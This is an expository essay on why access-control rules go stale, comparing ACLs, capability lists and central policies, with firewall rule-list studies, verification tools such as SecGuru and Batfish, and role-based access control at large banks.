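# Why central safety policies go stale and what keeps permissions attached to objects maintained

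## Central policies, attached permissions and what makes a rule stale

Access control is the part of computer security that governs which people and programs may use which resources, and how. For example, a company might let a program read its invoices but not change them, or someone might share a photo album with four relatives. The programs that need permissions now include AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses its own steps toward a goal, such as opening files, running software tools and sending messages.

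A central policy keeps access rules in one place, apart from the things they govern, and a dedicated team usually maintains it. An attached permission is stored on the thing it concerns, such as a file, a tool or a script, or travels with it, as in an access token. Both go out of date as people leave, teams delete databases, somebody renames a server, or a tool gains a feature that nobody had in mind when they approved the tool. How much repair work each change causes, and whether anyone notices that it's needed, depends on where the rule is stored and what it refers to. A model from 1971 is still the easiest way to see why.

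### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, drew all the permissions in a computer system as a single table, the access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, meaning a user or a running program (Lampson's word was "domain"). Each column stands for an object, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists what that subject may do to that object. Here is a small one, for a company with three AI agents and four resources:

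| | Tickets | Invoices | Code | Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | read | read | – | read |
| Billing agent | – | read, write | – | read |
| Coding agent | read | – | read, write | read |

Eight of the twelve cells hold something. In a large system most of the cells are empty, so hardly anybody stores the matrix as a matrix, as Sandhu and Samarati point out in *Access Control* (1994). One alternative is to store it by column. Each object then carries an access-control list (ACL) of who may do what to it, and the invoices carry the entries "support: read" and "billing: read, write". The other is to store it by row. Each subject then holds a list of capabilities, a capability being an unforgeable reference or token that both names an object and gives its holder the right to use it. (Lampson wrote of attaching a "column" of the matrix to each domain, but by the labels in the paper's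 own table it is a row.)

The two kinds of list hold the same information but make different questions easy to answer. The ACL for the invoices shows who can access them. Finding everything the support agent can reach means reading every object's ACL, and cutting off all its access means going through them all again. With capability lists, it is easy to find or cut off everything the agent can reach, but finding everyone who can access the invoices means searching every list. Capabilities are also easy to copy. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, imagined a user called Doe who shares some data with Smith and then realizes that it contains something confidential. Doe cannot disable the copy of the capability that Smith has stored. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, describe a way around this. Doe could give Smith a capability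 to a go-between that forwards requests, and later switch the go-between off. But Doe has to set that up before sharing.

A central policy compresses the matrix differently, by describing many cells with general rules. Lampson had already noticed the need, since a plain table of permissions would hold an entry for every subject merely to record that one file is public. Suppose that the tickets and invoices both sit in a customer folder. Five rules then reproduce the whole matrix:

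1. Every agent may read the wiki.
2. The support agent may read everything in the customer folder.
3. The billing agent may read and write invoices.
4. The coding agent may read tickets.
5. The coding agent may read and write code.

The saving is small here, but the wiki rule would still be one line with a thousand agents. Role-based access control works similarly, by giving permissions to roles and then giving people those roles. Software called a policy engine can apply central rules to each request an agent makes.

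These three are equivalent as snapshots, but Miller and colleagues object that a snapshot leaves out how the cells change, and that small differences in the rules for changing them can have large effects on security. Lampson did set out such rules (for example, an object's owner can add rights to its column), but they complain that people remember and teach only the table. They also point out that ACLs refer to subjects while capabilities refer to objects, so whoever edits ACLs has to keep track of which subjects exist. That is manageable when the subjects are employees with user accounts, but hard when subjects constantly appear and disappear, as AI agents do when they start other agents to handle parts of a job.

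### Four meanings of "centralized"

"Centralized" can describe where a system stores a rule, who may change the rule, where the system checks it, or which names the rule refers to. In practice, a system can be centralized in some of these senses and not in others.

Zanzibar is the permission system behind Google Drive, Photos, YouTube and hundreds of other Google services. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system stores more than two trillion access control lists, keeps copies in tens of data centers and answers millions of checks a second. Its storage and checking are about as centralized as they can be, but a typical entry records only that one user owns one document, and the person who changes the list may be someone sharing a photo with friends. A service can also set a general rule, such as making all editors of its documents viewers too, because a separate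 entry for each document would waste space and make later changes difficult.

Google Cloud works nearly the other way round. Its *Understanding allow policies* explains that administrators attach policies to resources, at most one to each. The resources form a tree with the organization at its root, and a policy on the organization applies to everything below it. Permissions from different levels add up, so a grant at any level is enough. A central team can therefore write what amounts to a central policy by attaching it to the organization, and the owner of a single project cannot cancel the grant by leaving it out of the project's own allow policy.

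Sandhu and Samarati list arrangements for who may change a rule, ranging from a single authorizer to owners who can pass on the right to administer their objects. They considered fully central administration infeasible in large distributed systems. Ownership can also fail. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a finance employee who falls ill after setting the permissions on a budget file so that no co-worker can open it, and whose manager cannot change them. Their remedy was a hierarchy in which a department administrator can step in. Because this gives administrators a lot of unchecked power, Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed logging each intervention, delaying it by a day, or requiring a second person to request the same change.

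Whether a rule stays current depends mostly on how it identifies the agents and files it covers. A rule can refer to one agent or to every agent, and to one file or to whatever is in a folder. It can identify them by a name, which people may later give to something else, or by a permanent number.

### How a rule goes wrong

A stale rule is one that no longer matches what its authors would want, because the people, objects or software it refers to have changed. If it allows access that nobody needs or would approve now, it causes an over-grant. If it blocks access that its authors would now allow, it causes a wrongful denial. A stale rule that affects no decision, because its target is gone or another rule always applies first, is called a dead rule.

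Google Cloud's documentation gives an example of a rule that never had any effect. A program's account receives a role through two entries, one permanent and one that expires on July 1, 2022. The account keeps the role after that date because the permanent entry still grants it. An auditor who read only the dated entry would think the access had ended.

An access rule that names a deleted user or a nonexistent role can take effect when someone reuses the name. *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, from the maintainers of Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, warns that an attacker who manages to create an account with a deleted user's name inherits that user's rights. This can also happen without an attacker. *Use user IDs in IAM policies for access control and automation*, from Amazon's cloud company AWS, describes policies that identify people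 by user name and so pass John Doe's permissions on to Jane Doe. *5 Kubernetes RBAC mistakes you must avoid*, from the software company Red Hat, describes a similar problem with roles. An entry that grants a nonexistent role has no effect until somebody reuses the role's name for another purpose, and then the entry starts granting privileges.

An old solution is never to reuse the identifiers of the things a system protects. Saltzer and Schroeder insisted on this and suggested taking identifiers from a clock too large ever to overflow. AWS applies the same idea to users and roles. When an administrator saves a policy that lets a particular role use a resource, AWS replaces the role's name with a permanent ID. If someone deletes the role and creates another with the same name, the policy doesn't give the new role access. Google Cloud treats deleted accounts the same way.

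This prevents an over-grant but can cause a wrongful denial, since a team that deletes a role by mistake and recreates it has to edit the policies that listed it. AWS also offers a condition that matches a role by name, and permissions under that condition carry over to the new role, whether or not the team wants them to. The choice between names and numbers therefore largely determines whether the rule fails by granting too much access or by wrongly denying it.

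Other rules go stale even though every name in them is still correct. An employee may move to another department and keep the same account. Sandhu and Samarati observe that deleting the account, which is how administrators often remove all of a person's access at once, doesn't help in this case. Tools can also change. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) discusses a tool that begins forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. Every rule that mentions the tool still matches it, and now permits a disclosure that the rule's author may never have considered. With agents, a rule can go stale during a single job, for instance when someone withdraws approval for a message already waiting in a queue.

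General rules carry a related risk because they also apply to things created later. Sandhu and Samarati count this as an advantage, because if secretaries may read and write all letters, a new letter needs no new rule. The Kubernetes maintainers, however, advise against wildcard permissions because a wildcard covers even types of object that do not exist yet. Both views seem right for their own cases, since the next letter will probably be much like the last one, but a new type of object in a system built for extension could be almost anything.

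### Counting the edits

The company with three agents shows how the upkeep differs. Suppose that the system denies any access that no rule allows, that all rules use plain names, and that the ACL on the wiki lists the three agents separately. Each change below starts from the original matrix. The new resource is a refunds file in the customer folder. The support agent should be able to read the file, and the billing agent should be able to read and write it.

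| Change | ACLs on the objects | Capability lists held by the agents | Central policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add refunds | 2 entries on one new list; otherwise 2 wrongful denials | 2 entries on two lists; otherwise 2 wrongful denials | 1 new rule, for billing; otherwise 1 wrongful denial |
| Delete tickets | No edits, nothing left over | 2 entries; otherwise 2 dead capabilities | 1 rule; otherwise 1 dead rule |
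| Retire the support agent | 3 entries on three lists; otherwise 3 dead entries | No edits, nothing left over | 1 rule; otherwise 1 dead rule |
| Rename the support agent | 3 entries on three lists; otherwise 3 dead entries and 3 wrongful denials | No edits, nothing left over | 1 rule; otherwise 1 dead rule and 2 wrongful denials |

When permissions are stored on the tickets themselves, deleting the tickets deletes the permissions too. If the lists are in a separate database, as in Zanzibar, a program has to remove them. But retiring the support agent leaves its name on every object that listed it, and nothing that happens to the invoices or the wiki will prompt anyone to check. With capability lists, the agent's list is deleted along with the agent, provided the agent never passed copies to others, while deleting an object leaves a useless capability with everyone who had access to the object.

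Let *r* be the number of filled cells in an agent's row and *c* the number in an object's column. With ACLs, retiring the agent takes *r* edits and deleting the object takes none. With capability lists, retiring the agent takes none and deleting the object takes *c*. A central policy needs one edit for each rule that names the agent or object, and the number of such rules need not grow with *r* or *c*. An agent with access to 4,000 documents would leave behind 4,000 ACL entries, but perhaps only one rule in a central policy.

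This is a strong argument for central policies, but the count leaves out some of the work. Someone on the central team has to learn that the agent is gone and work out what else a rule covers before changing it, which is easy with five rules but much harder with five thousand. ACLs can gain some of the same advantage by listing a group instead of individuals, but then someone has to maintain the group's membership too.

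People also discover missed edits sooner after a renaming than after a retirement, because a renamed support agent stops working and someone looks for the reason. After a retirement, the three dead entries do no harm until the company sets up another agent called "support", which is a likely name. The new agent can then read the tickets, the invoices and the wiki, although nobody decided that it should. The leftover central rule would likewise give it access to the tickets and the invoices. Permanent numbers would prevent this, and renaming an agent would no longer require edits anywhere.

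The effect of a missing rule also depends on the system's default. Sandhu and Samarati distinguish closed systems, which refuse any access that isn't explicitly permitted, from open ones, which allow any access that isn't explicitly prohibited. If no one wrote a rule for a refunds file in an open system, all three agents, including the coding agent, could access it, and no one would have a failed request to report.

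Four questions bring out these differences in any system, whether it protects a network, a shared folder or the tools of an AI agent:

1. What does the rule refer to? It may be a name, a permanent number, a whole class of things, or a tool whose behavior can change under the same name.
2. Who maintains it? The owner of a file knows what the file is for but may be ill, or gone. A central team is easier to find and further from the work.
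3. What tells them that it is wrong? A wrongful denial usually produces a complaint. For deleted accounts there may be a visible trace: Google Cloud puts "deleted:" in front of the account's name, and in AWS policies a string of random-looking characters appears where the name used to be. Somebody still has to open the policy to see it. An over-grant to an account in daily use leaves no such trace.
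4. What removes it? Deleting an object can take its permissions along, and an expiry date can end a grant that everyone has forgotten. Otherwise the job often falls to a person. AWS leaves the entry for a deleted user or role in place until someone edits the policy, and the Kubernetes maintainers ask administrators to search for redundant entries at regular intervals.

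## Firewall rule lists

A firewall controls which traffic may pass between two networks. Data crosses a network in packets, and each packet has a header that gives its source, destination, and port, which is a number that stands for a service such as web pages or remote logins. The firewall uses this information to find a matching rule in a list. The list is a central policy because it sits on the firewall, apart from the machines behind it, and a network team usually maintains it. Network engineers also call this kind of list an ACL, but the order of its rules matters, unlike the order of entries in a file's ACL.

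The firewall reads from the top, applies the first rule that matches the packet and ignores the rest. Suppose that a company's servers include a web server and a build server, on which programmers assemble their software, and that its firewall has four rules:

1. Permit web traffic from anywhere to the web server.
2. Deny all traffic from the contractors' network to the company's servers.
3. Permit remote logins from the contractors' network to the build server.
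4. Deny everything.

Rule 2 catches every packet that rule 3 could match, so rule 3 is a dead rule and contractors cannot log in to the build server. Somebody may have written rule 3 for a contractor and put it in the wrong place, or may have added rule 2 later, when the contract ended, without removing rule 3, and the list would look the same in both cases.

Tidying up even this list takes some care. Deleting rule 3 changes nothing. Deleting rules 2 and 3 together also changes nothing, since rule 4 blocks the same traffic. But an engineer might reasonably delete only rule 2 because rule 4 already denies everything, and then rule 3 would take effect and let contractors log in to the build server. The order of rules 1 and 2 also matters, because contractors can open the company's website only if rule 1 comes first.

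### How rules hide one another

*Misconfiguration Management of Network Security Components* (2019) calls a rule shadowed if it never applies because an earlier rule, or a combination of earlier rules, already matches all its packets. Combinations are harder to find, because an engineer who compares rules two at a time will miss a case where two earlier rules each cover half of a later rule's addresses. Even a list of 3,000 rules has about 4.5 million pairs to compare. A rule is redundant if removing it would not change what the firewall does. Rule 3 in the example is redundant from the start, and rule 2 becomes redundant once rule 3 is removed.

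New rules often override old ones because engineers put them at the top of the list. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this placement as the default and common practice. A rule at the top works whatever is below it, so an engineer with an urgent request can add one without understanding the rest of the list. But any older rule for the same traffic stops working, and nothing in that rule's line shows it.

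A university network operator told Ding and colleagues that the network team deploys new rules first and resolves conflicts only when users report them. Those reports will reveal wrongly blocked access but hardly any rules that allow too much.

The best recent measurement of overlapping rules comes from *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025). The researchers examined 11,088 access control lists from a university campus and counted two rules as conflicting if some packet could match both and the rules would treat it differently. They found a conflict in 37.7% of the lists, and 27% of those lists had more than 20 conflicts. In the wide-area network of a large cloud provider, 69 of 237 distinct lists had overlapping rules. Of those 69, 48 had more than 20 overlaps, and one had over 100.

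Many of these conflicts are harmless, because permitting one machine and then denying everyone else is the ordinary way to write an exception. When Mondal and colleagues left out pairs in which one rule's traffic lies wholly inside the other's, the campus figure fell to about 18.6%. But that also leaves out cases like rules 2 and 3 above, in which the earlier rule covers all of the later one's traffic, so the later one never takes effect. Neither percentage therefore counts dead rules. The figures do show that in a large minority of lists, nobody can safely move or delete a rule without reading others.

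### Wool's audits of company firewalls

Rules can let in traffic they shouldn't whether or not they overlap, but companies rarely let outsiders see enough to check for this. In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, Wool (2004) examined 37 rule sets from firewalls made by Check Point, looking for twelve errors that general security guidance warns against, such as letting any service in from outside. Nine of the twelve appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Only one firewall had as few as one error.

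*Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) repeated the exercise with 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco firewalls. This time it covered 36 types of error, all of which could occur on either make. More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule that let some source use any service at any destination. About 42% let in Microsoft's file-sharing traffic, which several internet worms of the time used to spread.

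Wool acknowledges that the sample might lean toward complex and badly configured firewalls, because the organizations wanted an audit and were willing to buy software for it. Wool also cofounded the company that sells the software. The 84 firewalls were a tiny share of the hundreds of thousands then in use. But Wool points out that colleagues in the industry had the same impression, and that people outside a company seldom get to see its real rule sets.

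Both studies found more errors in more complicated rule sets. To compare the two makes in 2010, Wool defined a measure called firewall complexity, or FC. For a Check Point firewall it is

FC = rules × interfaces + objects

An interface is a connection to one network, and an object is a named machine or group of machines that rules can mention. Wool multiplies the number of rules by the number of interfaces because a Check Point firewall applies its one list to all of them, whereas a Cisco firewall of that period had a separate list for each. For a Cisco firewall, FC is the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50 for boilerplate. A Check Point firewall with the median number of rules (79), interfaces (4) and objects (572) in Wool's sample has an FC of 888.

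The line that best fits the data is roughly

errors ≈ 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10

where "errors" means how many of the 36 types a firewall has. An FC of 1,000 predicts 14 and an FC of 10,000 predicts 22. Wool calls the prediction crude but fairly accurate. "Crude" is fair: at an FC of 1,000, the lines that Wool drew one standard deviation above and below the fit are at about 21 and 8.

### Would smaller firewalls have fewer errors?

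Wool therefore advised companies to give a new subnet (a section of the network) its own small firewall instead of connecting it to the main one and adding more rules there.

Wool's own formula does not support this advice. It predicts 14 error types for one firewall of FC 1,000. It predicts 8 × 2 − 10 = 6 for a firewall of FC 100, so ten of those would have 60 in total.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the formula multiplies rules by interfaces, and splitting a firewall leaves fewer interfaces on each one. Suppose the large firewall has 60 rules, 340 objects and 11 interfaces, one for the internet and ten for subnets, which gives an FC of 1,000. If ten firewalls with two interfaces each share the rules and objects evenly, each has an FC of 6 × 2 + 34 = 46. The formula then predicts 3.3 error types per firewall, or 33 in total, which is more than twice as many as before. Each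 small firewall would need an FC of about 27 to match the large one, and the 46 doesn't include copies of rules or objects that several subnets need.

The case against the advice is even stronger when adding a single subnet. The formula predicts 0.3 more error types if the subnet raises the main firewall's FC from 1,000 to 1,100, but six more if it gets a new firewall with an FC of 100.

However, I don't think a network team should take this as a case for one enormous firewall. Wool counted each type of error once per firewall, because an attacker needs only one way in. A firewall that already lets in any service could therefore gain twenty more rules of the same kind without raising its error count, which is probably part of why the curve flattens. The ten small firewalls might also repeat the same six errors, and a hole in one of them exposes one subnet, while a hole in the main firewall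 could expose all ten. The data support the claim that complicated rule sets have more kinds of error, but they don't show that splitting up a rule set removes any.

The audits also don't show that rules decay. Each one looked at a firewall once, and a rule that lets in any service may have been a mistake on the day somebody wrote it. Wool would not have counted a narrow permission for a server that the company switched off years ago, because it breaks no general guideline. The 2004 study does give one hint about age. Check Point had introduced safer default settings, and firewalls with the newer software averaged 7.17 errors, against 9.63 for the older versions. Wool had hoped for a drop of up to five, and thought the most likely reason for the shortfall was that companies that upgraded an existing firewall kept their old rules, including the insecure settings.

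*Provably Secure Networks* (2017) describes a clearer case of a stale rule, in a firewall with 373 rules. A table of which parts of the network could reach which others by remote login showed that somebody had accidentally left remote login enabled after an update. This is only one firewall, and finding out how often such mistakes happen requires following many firewalls over time.

### Five years at two universities

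Kim, Benson and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Network Configuration*, counted what people had added, deleted and modified in the settings of network devices at Georgia Tech and the University of Wisconsin over five years. They could do this because both universities stored the settings in a version control system, which programmers use to record every change to their code.

| Firewalls | Georgia Tech | Wisconsin |
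|---|---|---|
| Number of firewalls | 365 | 325 |
| Lines added | 249,595 | 193,499 |
| Lines deleted | 118,571 | 73,827 |
| Lines modified | 171,005 | 161,863 |
| Lines added per line deleted | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The lists at these two universities grew a lot, although administrators did delete some rules. Much of the growth came from new firewalls, which need rules even if every old rule elsewhere is up to date. Wisconsin started deploying these firewalls in January 2006 and added around 260 of them by April 2010.

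Line counts can mislead in the other direction too. In 2007 Georgia Tech moved many of its access rules to new firewalls and removed the old copies several days later. Such a move produces both additions and deletions, although nobody has reconsidered any permissions.

Around January 2008, Georgia Tech removed several subnets from its network, which made hundreds of lines of access rules on its core routers obsolete, and the staff purged them. A file's ACL disappears when the file is deleted, but a person had to remove these router rules. The loss of whole subnets was apparently noticeable enough to prompt the clean-up.

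The firewalls at Georgia Tech and Wisconsin were closer to attached permissions than one big company firewall is, since each protected a small part of the network and somebody who worked there often wrote its rules. Georgia Tech gave each subnet its own virtual firewall, which runs as software alongside many others on one physical machine. At Wisconsin, department administrators often managed the rules and a member of the central staff checked and uploaded them, which is why firewall changes peaked around eight in the evening. In 2008 Wisconsin removed the departments' access to the firewalls' management screens and made them submit all changes to the central team. Having small firewalls with local editors may explain why people deleted so much, but Kim and colleagues had no large central list to compare with, so their figures can't settle the question.

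More recent evidence on change over time comes from detection rules, a related kind of rule that raises an alarm when a computer's logs show something suspicious. Maintainers add exclusions to these rules to stop false alarms, for instance from a backup program. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes a study in which Long and Evans traced nine years of changes in two public collections. Maintainers had revised the logic of 56% of the rules, and for about a third of rules they had alternated between catching more and suppressing false alarms. When they reversed a change, they typically did so within days (the median was 114.5 hours).

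The median covers only changes that someone later reversed, so it doesn't show that maintenance is prompt. A rule that someone narrowed in 2021 and never widened again has no effect on it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that exclusions in detection rules accumulate and persist, as one would expect, since every false alarm annoys someone but nobody notices a missing one. Nobody notices an overly broad firewall permission either, but firewall rules and detection rules are different enough that the percentages don't carry over.

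### Checking what a list means

Firewall rules need so much editing partly because they refer to machines by network address. *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues) reports that in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the high-level policies stay much the same while the addresses in them change all the time. *Safely and Automatically Updating In-Network ACL Configurations with Intent Language* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem at the Chinese company Alibaba, which deployed, retired or upgraded services every day. Permitting new addresses there often had unexpected side effects elsewhere in the network. Addresses, like user names, can also be reused. If a company gives a retired server's address to a new machine, that machine receives whatever traffic the old rules still permit.

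Jayaraman and Bjørner built a tool called SecGuru to check such changes. It has been in use since 2013, according to *Validating datacenters at scale* (2019), which they wrote with many colleagues. Microsoft says SecGuru replaced reviews in which people worked through "what if" questions by hand.

SecGuru turns a rule list into a logical formula that is true for exactly those packets that the firewall lets through. Write r1 for "the packet matches rule 1", and so on. At a permit rule, the packet passes if it matches the rule or if the rest of the list lets it through. At a deny rule, it passes only if it doesn't match and the rest of the list lets it through. A packet that reaches the end without a match doesn't pass. The four-rule list from the beginning becomes

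r1 or (not r2 and (r3 or (not r4 and false)))

The innermost bracket is always false, which leaves "r1 or (not r2 and r3)". Every packet that matches rule 3 also matches rule 2, so "not r2 and r3" is never true either. The expression therefore reduces to r1, and the four rules together permit web traffic to the web server and nothing else.

For lists with thousands of rules, SecGuru passes the formula to Z3, a program that proves logical statements. Testing every possible packet would be infeasible because the two addresses and two ports in a header alone allow 2⁹⁶ combinations. SecGuru checked a requirement in about 0.3 seconds on real lists of 200 to 1,000 rules.

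Each requirement, called a contract, says that the firewall must allow or block certain traffic, without mentioning any particular rule. One example is "nobody on the internet can reach the management machines". SecGuru reports whether the list satisfies the contract for all of that traffic, part of it, or none. Engineers can recheck a collection of contracts after every change, as programmers do with regression tests, to make sure that nothing they rely on has broken.

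SecGuru can also compare two versions of a list by finding the packets that one version allows and the other blocks, which it describes as ranges of addresses and ports. If someone deletes rule 2 from the example, an ordinary text comparison shows a missing "Deny" line, while SecGuru would report that contractors can now log in to the build server.

### Cutting down old lists

Microsoft's Edge ACL, the rule list on the routers that connect its datacenters to the internet, had grown over several years through ad hoc changes to more than 3,000 rules, and updates often caused outages. The engineers first separated the traffic they understood from the traffic they called "don't cares", and wrote contracts for the former. They ran all the contracts before each change and added new ones afterwards to cover the change. In this way they reduced the list to fewer than 1,000 lines without any major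 outage.

This is the company's own account, and Jayaraman and colleagues don't say how many small outages there were or how many of the deleted rules still permitted something. Still, cutting two-thirds of a list that people had been afraid to change is impressive. The team also had to find out what the list was for in order to write the contracts.

The online marketplace eBay achieved something similar with Batfish, an open-source tool for analyzing network settings. Ceseracciu explains in *Safe ACL Change through Model-based Analysis* that unneeded entries had piled up in the list at the edge of eBay's network because an unused entry does no immediate harm, but removing one might block traffic the site needs. Reordering entries was also risky. In one step, the team merged two permissions and put them below a rule that denied traffic to a whole subnet, which would have cut off a machine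 that the original list allowed. Batfish produced an example of the traffic that would have been lost, and the engineers moved the merged rule above the denial. The team eventually cut the policy by 80%, and the time needed for a change fell from months to under a week.

eBay's team required each new version of the rules to treat all traffic exactly as the old one did. This made it safe to remove dead and redundant rules, but it also preserved all excess access, including any exception for a server that nobody used any more. Ceseracciu says the clean-up makes it easier to remove unneeded exceptions later. Microsoft's looser contracts left the "don't cares" open to change, so its engineers could remove access as well as redundant rules.

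### What the tools need from people

A program can find a dead rule from the list alone, but finding an over-grant also requires information about what people want now, which is usually not written down. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, name the lack of precise specifications as one of the main obstacles to using Batfish. Even a plain request such as "Set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts" is ambiguous. It might mean that every machine in A can reach every machine in B, that some machine in A can reach some machine in B, or one of two things in between. The tool also finds violations that are real but uninteresting, such as a network switch dropping packets with forged return addresses, and a long list of these can make a serious one hard to spot.

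Mondal and colleagues propose asking for the missing information when someone adds a rule. Their prototype handles route maps, which are ordered lists like ACLs but decide which routes a router accepts or passes on to its neighbors. A language model writes the new rule, then a separate program shows the engineer an example route that would be handled differently depending on where the rule goes, and the engineer chooses the outcome. The prototype could only place the rule at the top or bottom of the list, but they also describe a general method, meant for ACLs as well, in which each answer eliminates half of the remaining positions. With 100 overlapping rules, seven questions would be enough. Neither the prototype nor the general method helps with rules that were right when added but went stale later.

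Traffic records are some help in finding permissions to remove. Al Farooq, Akash and Sarker proposed in 2026 to reconstruct from firewall logs which rule had allowed or blocked which traffic. A permission that no traffic has used for a year is a good candidate for removal, though it may belong to a backup site needed only in an emergency. Logs are less help with an excessive permission that is used every day.

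Contracts can go stale as well. Azure avoids part of the problem by generating them from templates and each datacenter's current settings, so nobody has to rewrite them by hand when an address changes. But if a contract requires access that nobody needs any more, the test will fail when an engineer tries to remove that access. Azure also checks its live devices continuously. The differences it finds commonly come from administrators debugging an urgent problem, when it is tempting to open up more access than necessary. Without the check, some of those changes would presumably have stayed.

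The same checks could work on rules for AI agents if those rules refer only to things a program can list. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) points out that software can detect all the standard kinds of firewall conflict because addresses and ports come from finite sets. A rule that lets one agent use one tool on one folder is similar enough that a program could compare two versions of a policy and list every difference. But if a rule applies whenever a model judges a message to be confidential, the program has no complete set of cases to compare.

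## Role-based access in large organizations

Firewall rules need frequent editing partly because they identify machines by addresses that keep changing. Rules that name employees have a similar problem, since people join, leave and change jobs. With role-based access control (RBAC), organizations try to avoid this problem by writing rules for jobs instead of people.

A role-based access control (RBAC) system keeps two lists. One gives each role's permissions, and the other gives the users who hold each role. A user may do whatever any of their roles allows. Suppose a bank has 40 tellers who all need the same 25 permissions. Granting these one by one takes 40 × 25 = 1,000 entries. With a teller role, it takes 25 entries for the permissions and 40 for the people, or 65 in total. When a teller leaves, an administrator removes one entry instead of 25.

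According to *Role-Based Access Control in Retrospect* (Franqueira and Wieringa, 2012), role-based access control assumes that people change roles often, that the roles and their permissions stay much the same, and that there are far fewer roles than users. A bank that reorganizes every year has to keep redefining the roles and permissions that were supposed to be stable.

Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role includes the permissions of a junior one. *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* (Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, 2001) gives an example with two kinds of financial analyst. The clerk's role has 16 access rights, and the group manager's has the same 16 and six more, so with a hierarchy the manager's role would need six entries instead of 22. The drawback is that managers also get any right later given to clerks, whether or not they should have it. Franqueira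 and Wieringa mention a project manager who would inherit a programmer's right to change software in live use, perhaps without the skill to do it safely.

### How roles multiply

A company with 8 departments, 5 grades and 6 regions has 8 + 5 + 6 = 19 attribute values. If an employee's permissions depend on all three attributes, the company may need a role for every combination, which makes 8 × 5 × 6 = 240 roles. Opening a seventh region then adds one value but 40 roles. With 1,200 employees, 240 roles means an average of five people per role, so much of the saving from the teller example is gone.

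A company could define 19 roles and give each employee three of them. This works for permissions that depend on one attribute, such as reading the northern office's calendar, but employees get all the permissions of every role they hold. If the "loans" role opens all loan files and the "north" role opens all northern files, somebody with both can open loan files from every region and northern files from every department. With plain roles, a company that wants to open only the northern loan files needs a separate role for that combination.

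Some of the 240 combinations will never occur. A small region may have no legal department, for example. But exceptions add more roles. Franqueira and Wieringa's examples include bank tellers on probation, who have fewer permissions than other tellers. If probation mattered in every job, it would double the 240 roles to 480. Doctors who should see only their own patients' records might each need their own role. Even a temporary exception, such as a northern loan clerk covering for a sick colleague in the south, can require a new role with one member, and somebody has to remember to delete it when the colleague returns. This growth is usually called role explosion.

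Merging similar roles reduces their number but can give people permissions they don't need. Suppose that 30 northern tellers and 50 southern tellers have 20 permissions each, and that 18 of these are the same. A merged role needs 22 permissions for everyone to keep working, so each of the 80 tellers gains two that they don't need. Eliminating one role therefore creates 160 over-grants. The company could instead keep only the 18 shared permissions, but then all 80 tellers would lose something they use and would probably complain the same day. An administrator who wants to avoid complaints will choose the role with 22 permissions.

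Franqueira and Wieringa describe the same dilemma with staff from partner companies, whose duties are hard to see from outside. The company either creates a separate role for almost every one of them or puts them into existing roles that give them more access than they need.

Merging two roles can cause confusion even when their permissions are identical. *2010 Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control* (O'Connor and Loomis, 2010) gives the example of a clerk and a loan officer who need the same access. A single "loan officer" role would cover both, but a manager reviewing access would see the clerk listed as a loan officer and could reasonably think it was a mistake.

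### Dresdner Bank's 1,300 roles

Companies seldom publish how many roles they have. Schaad and colleagues could report figures for Dresdner Bank, a German bank with 50,659 employees, because its staff cooperated with the study. Before 1990, most programs on the bank's mainframes had their own files of access rights, and administrators had to set each employee's rights separately in each program. The bank then built a central role system, which served more than 60 applications by 2001.

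Each role at the bank combined an official position, such as clerk or group manager, with a job function, such as financial analyst. There were 65 positions and 368 functions, which makes 23,920 possible roles. The bank used only about 1,300 of them for about 40,000 users, or one role for every 31 users.

The number of roles stayed this low partly because many combinations, such as a secretary who sits on the board, don't exist. Leaving the branch out of the role also helped Dresdner Bank avoid a role explosion. With 1,459 branches, giving each its own version of just ten roles would have created 14,590 roles. Instead, for some applications, the system separately checked which unit an employee belonged to, so that a financial advisor could open accounts only at their own branch.

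The bank was also good at removing access. Every night, a program copied each employee's position, function and unit from the personnel database into the access system. When someone left, their roles disappeared without anybody in the access team having to hear about it. The personnel department has its own reasons to record departures, so the access rules stayed current as a by-product of other work. (One danger was that deleting a person from the database also deleted all their work, unless somebody had taken steps to save it.)

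The arrangement didn't cover consultants and other temporary workers, who numbered in the hundreds at any time. They weren't in the personnel database, so the access team created their accounts by hand and assigned them applications directly, without roles. When a consultant left, the team usually deactivated the account but kept it, since many consultants came back for another project. AI agents are in a similar position, because personnel departments don't normally record when they start and stop work.

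Employees could also hold up to four roles, for instance while covering for a sick colleague, and all their roles were active at once. Schaad and colleagues warn that this could give a person more access than their current task required, or combine rights that the bank wanted to keep apart.

Schaad and colleagues did not examine whether people still needed the permissions inside the 1,300 roles. The nightly update couldn't show this either, because it recorded that someone was now a financial analyst but not which programs financial analysts still used.

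### Role counts from vendors

Most other published counts come from people who sold role software. *Observations on the Role Life-Cycle in the Context of Enterprise Security Management* (2002), by Kern, Kuhlmann and colleagues, lists three unnamed customers of Systor, the German company where Kern and Kuhlmann worked. Two of the paper's coauthors also co-wrote the Dresdner Bank study. Kern's *Advanced Features for Enterprise-Wide Role-Based Access Control* (2002) adds an unnamed "large German bank".

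| Organization | Users | Roles | Users for each role | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresdner Bank | about 40,000 | about 1,300 | 31 | Schaad and colleagues |
| Insurance company A | 17,000 | 120 | 142 | Kern and colleagues |
| Bank A | 30,000 | 400 | 75 | Kern and colleagues |
| Bank B | 31,000 | 450 | 69 | Kern and colleagues |
| Large German bank | 40,000 | 400 | 100 | Kern |

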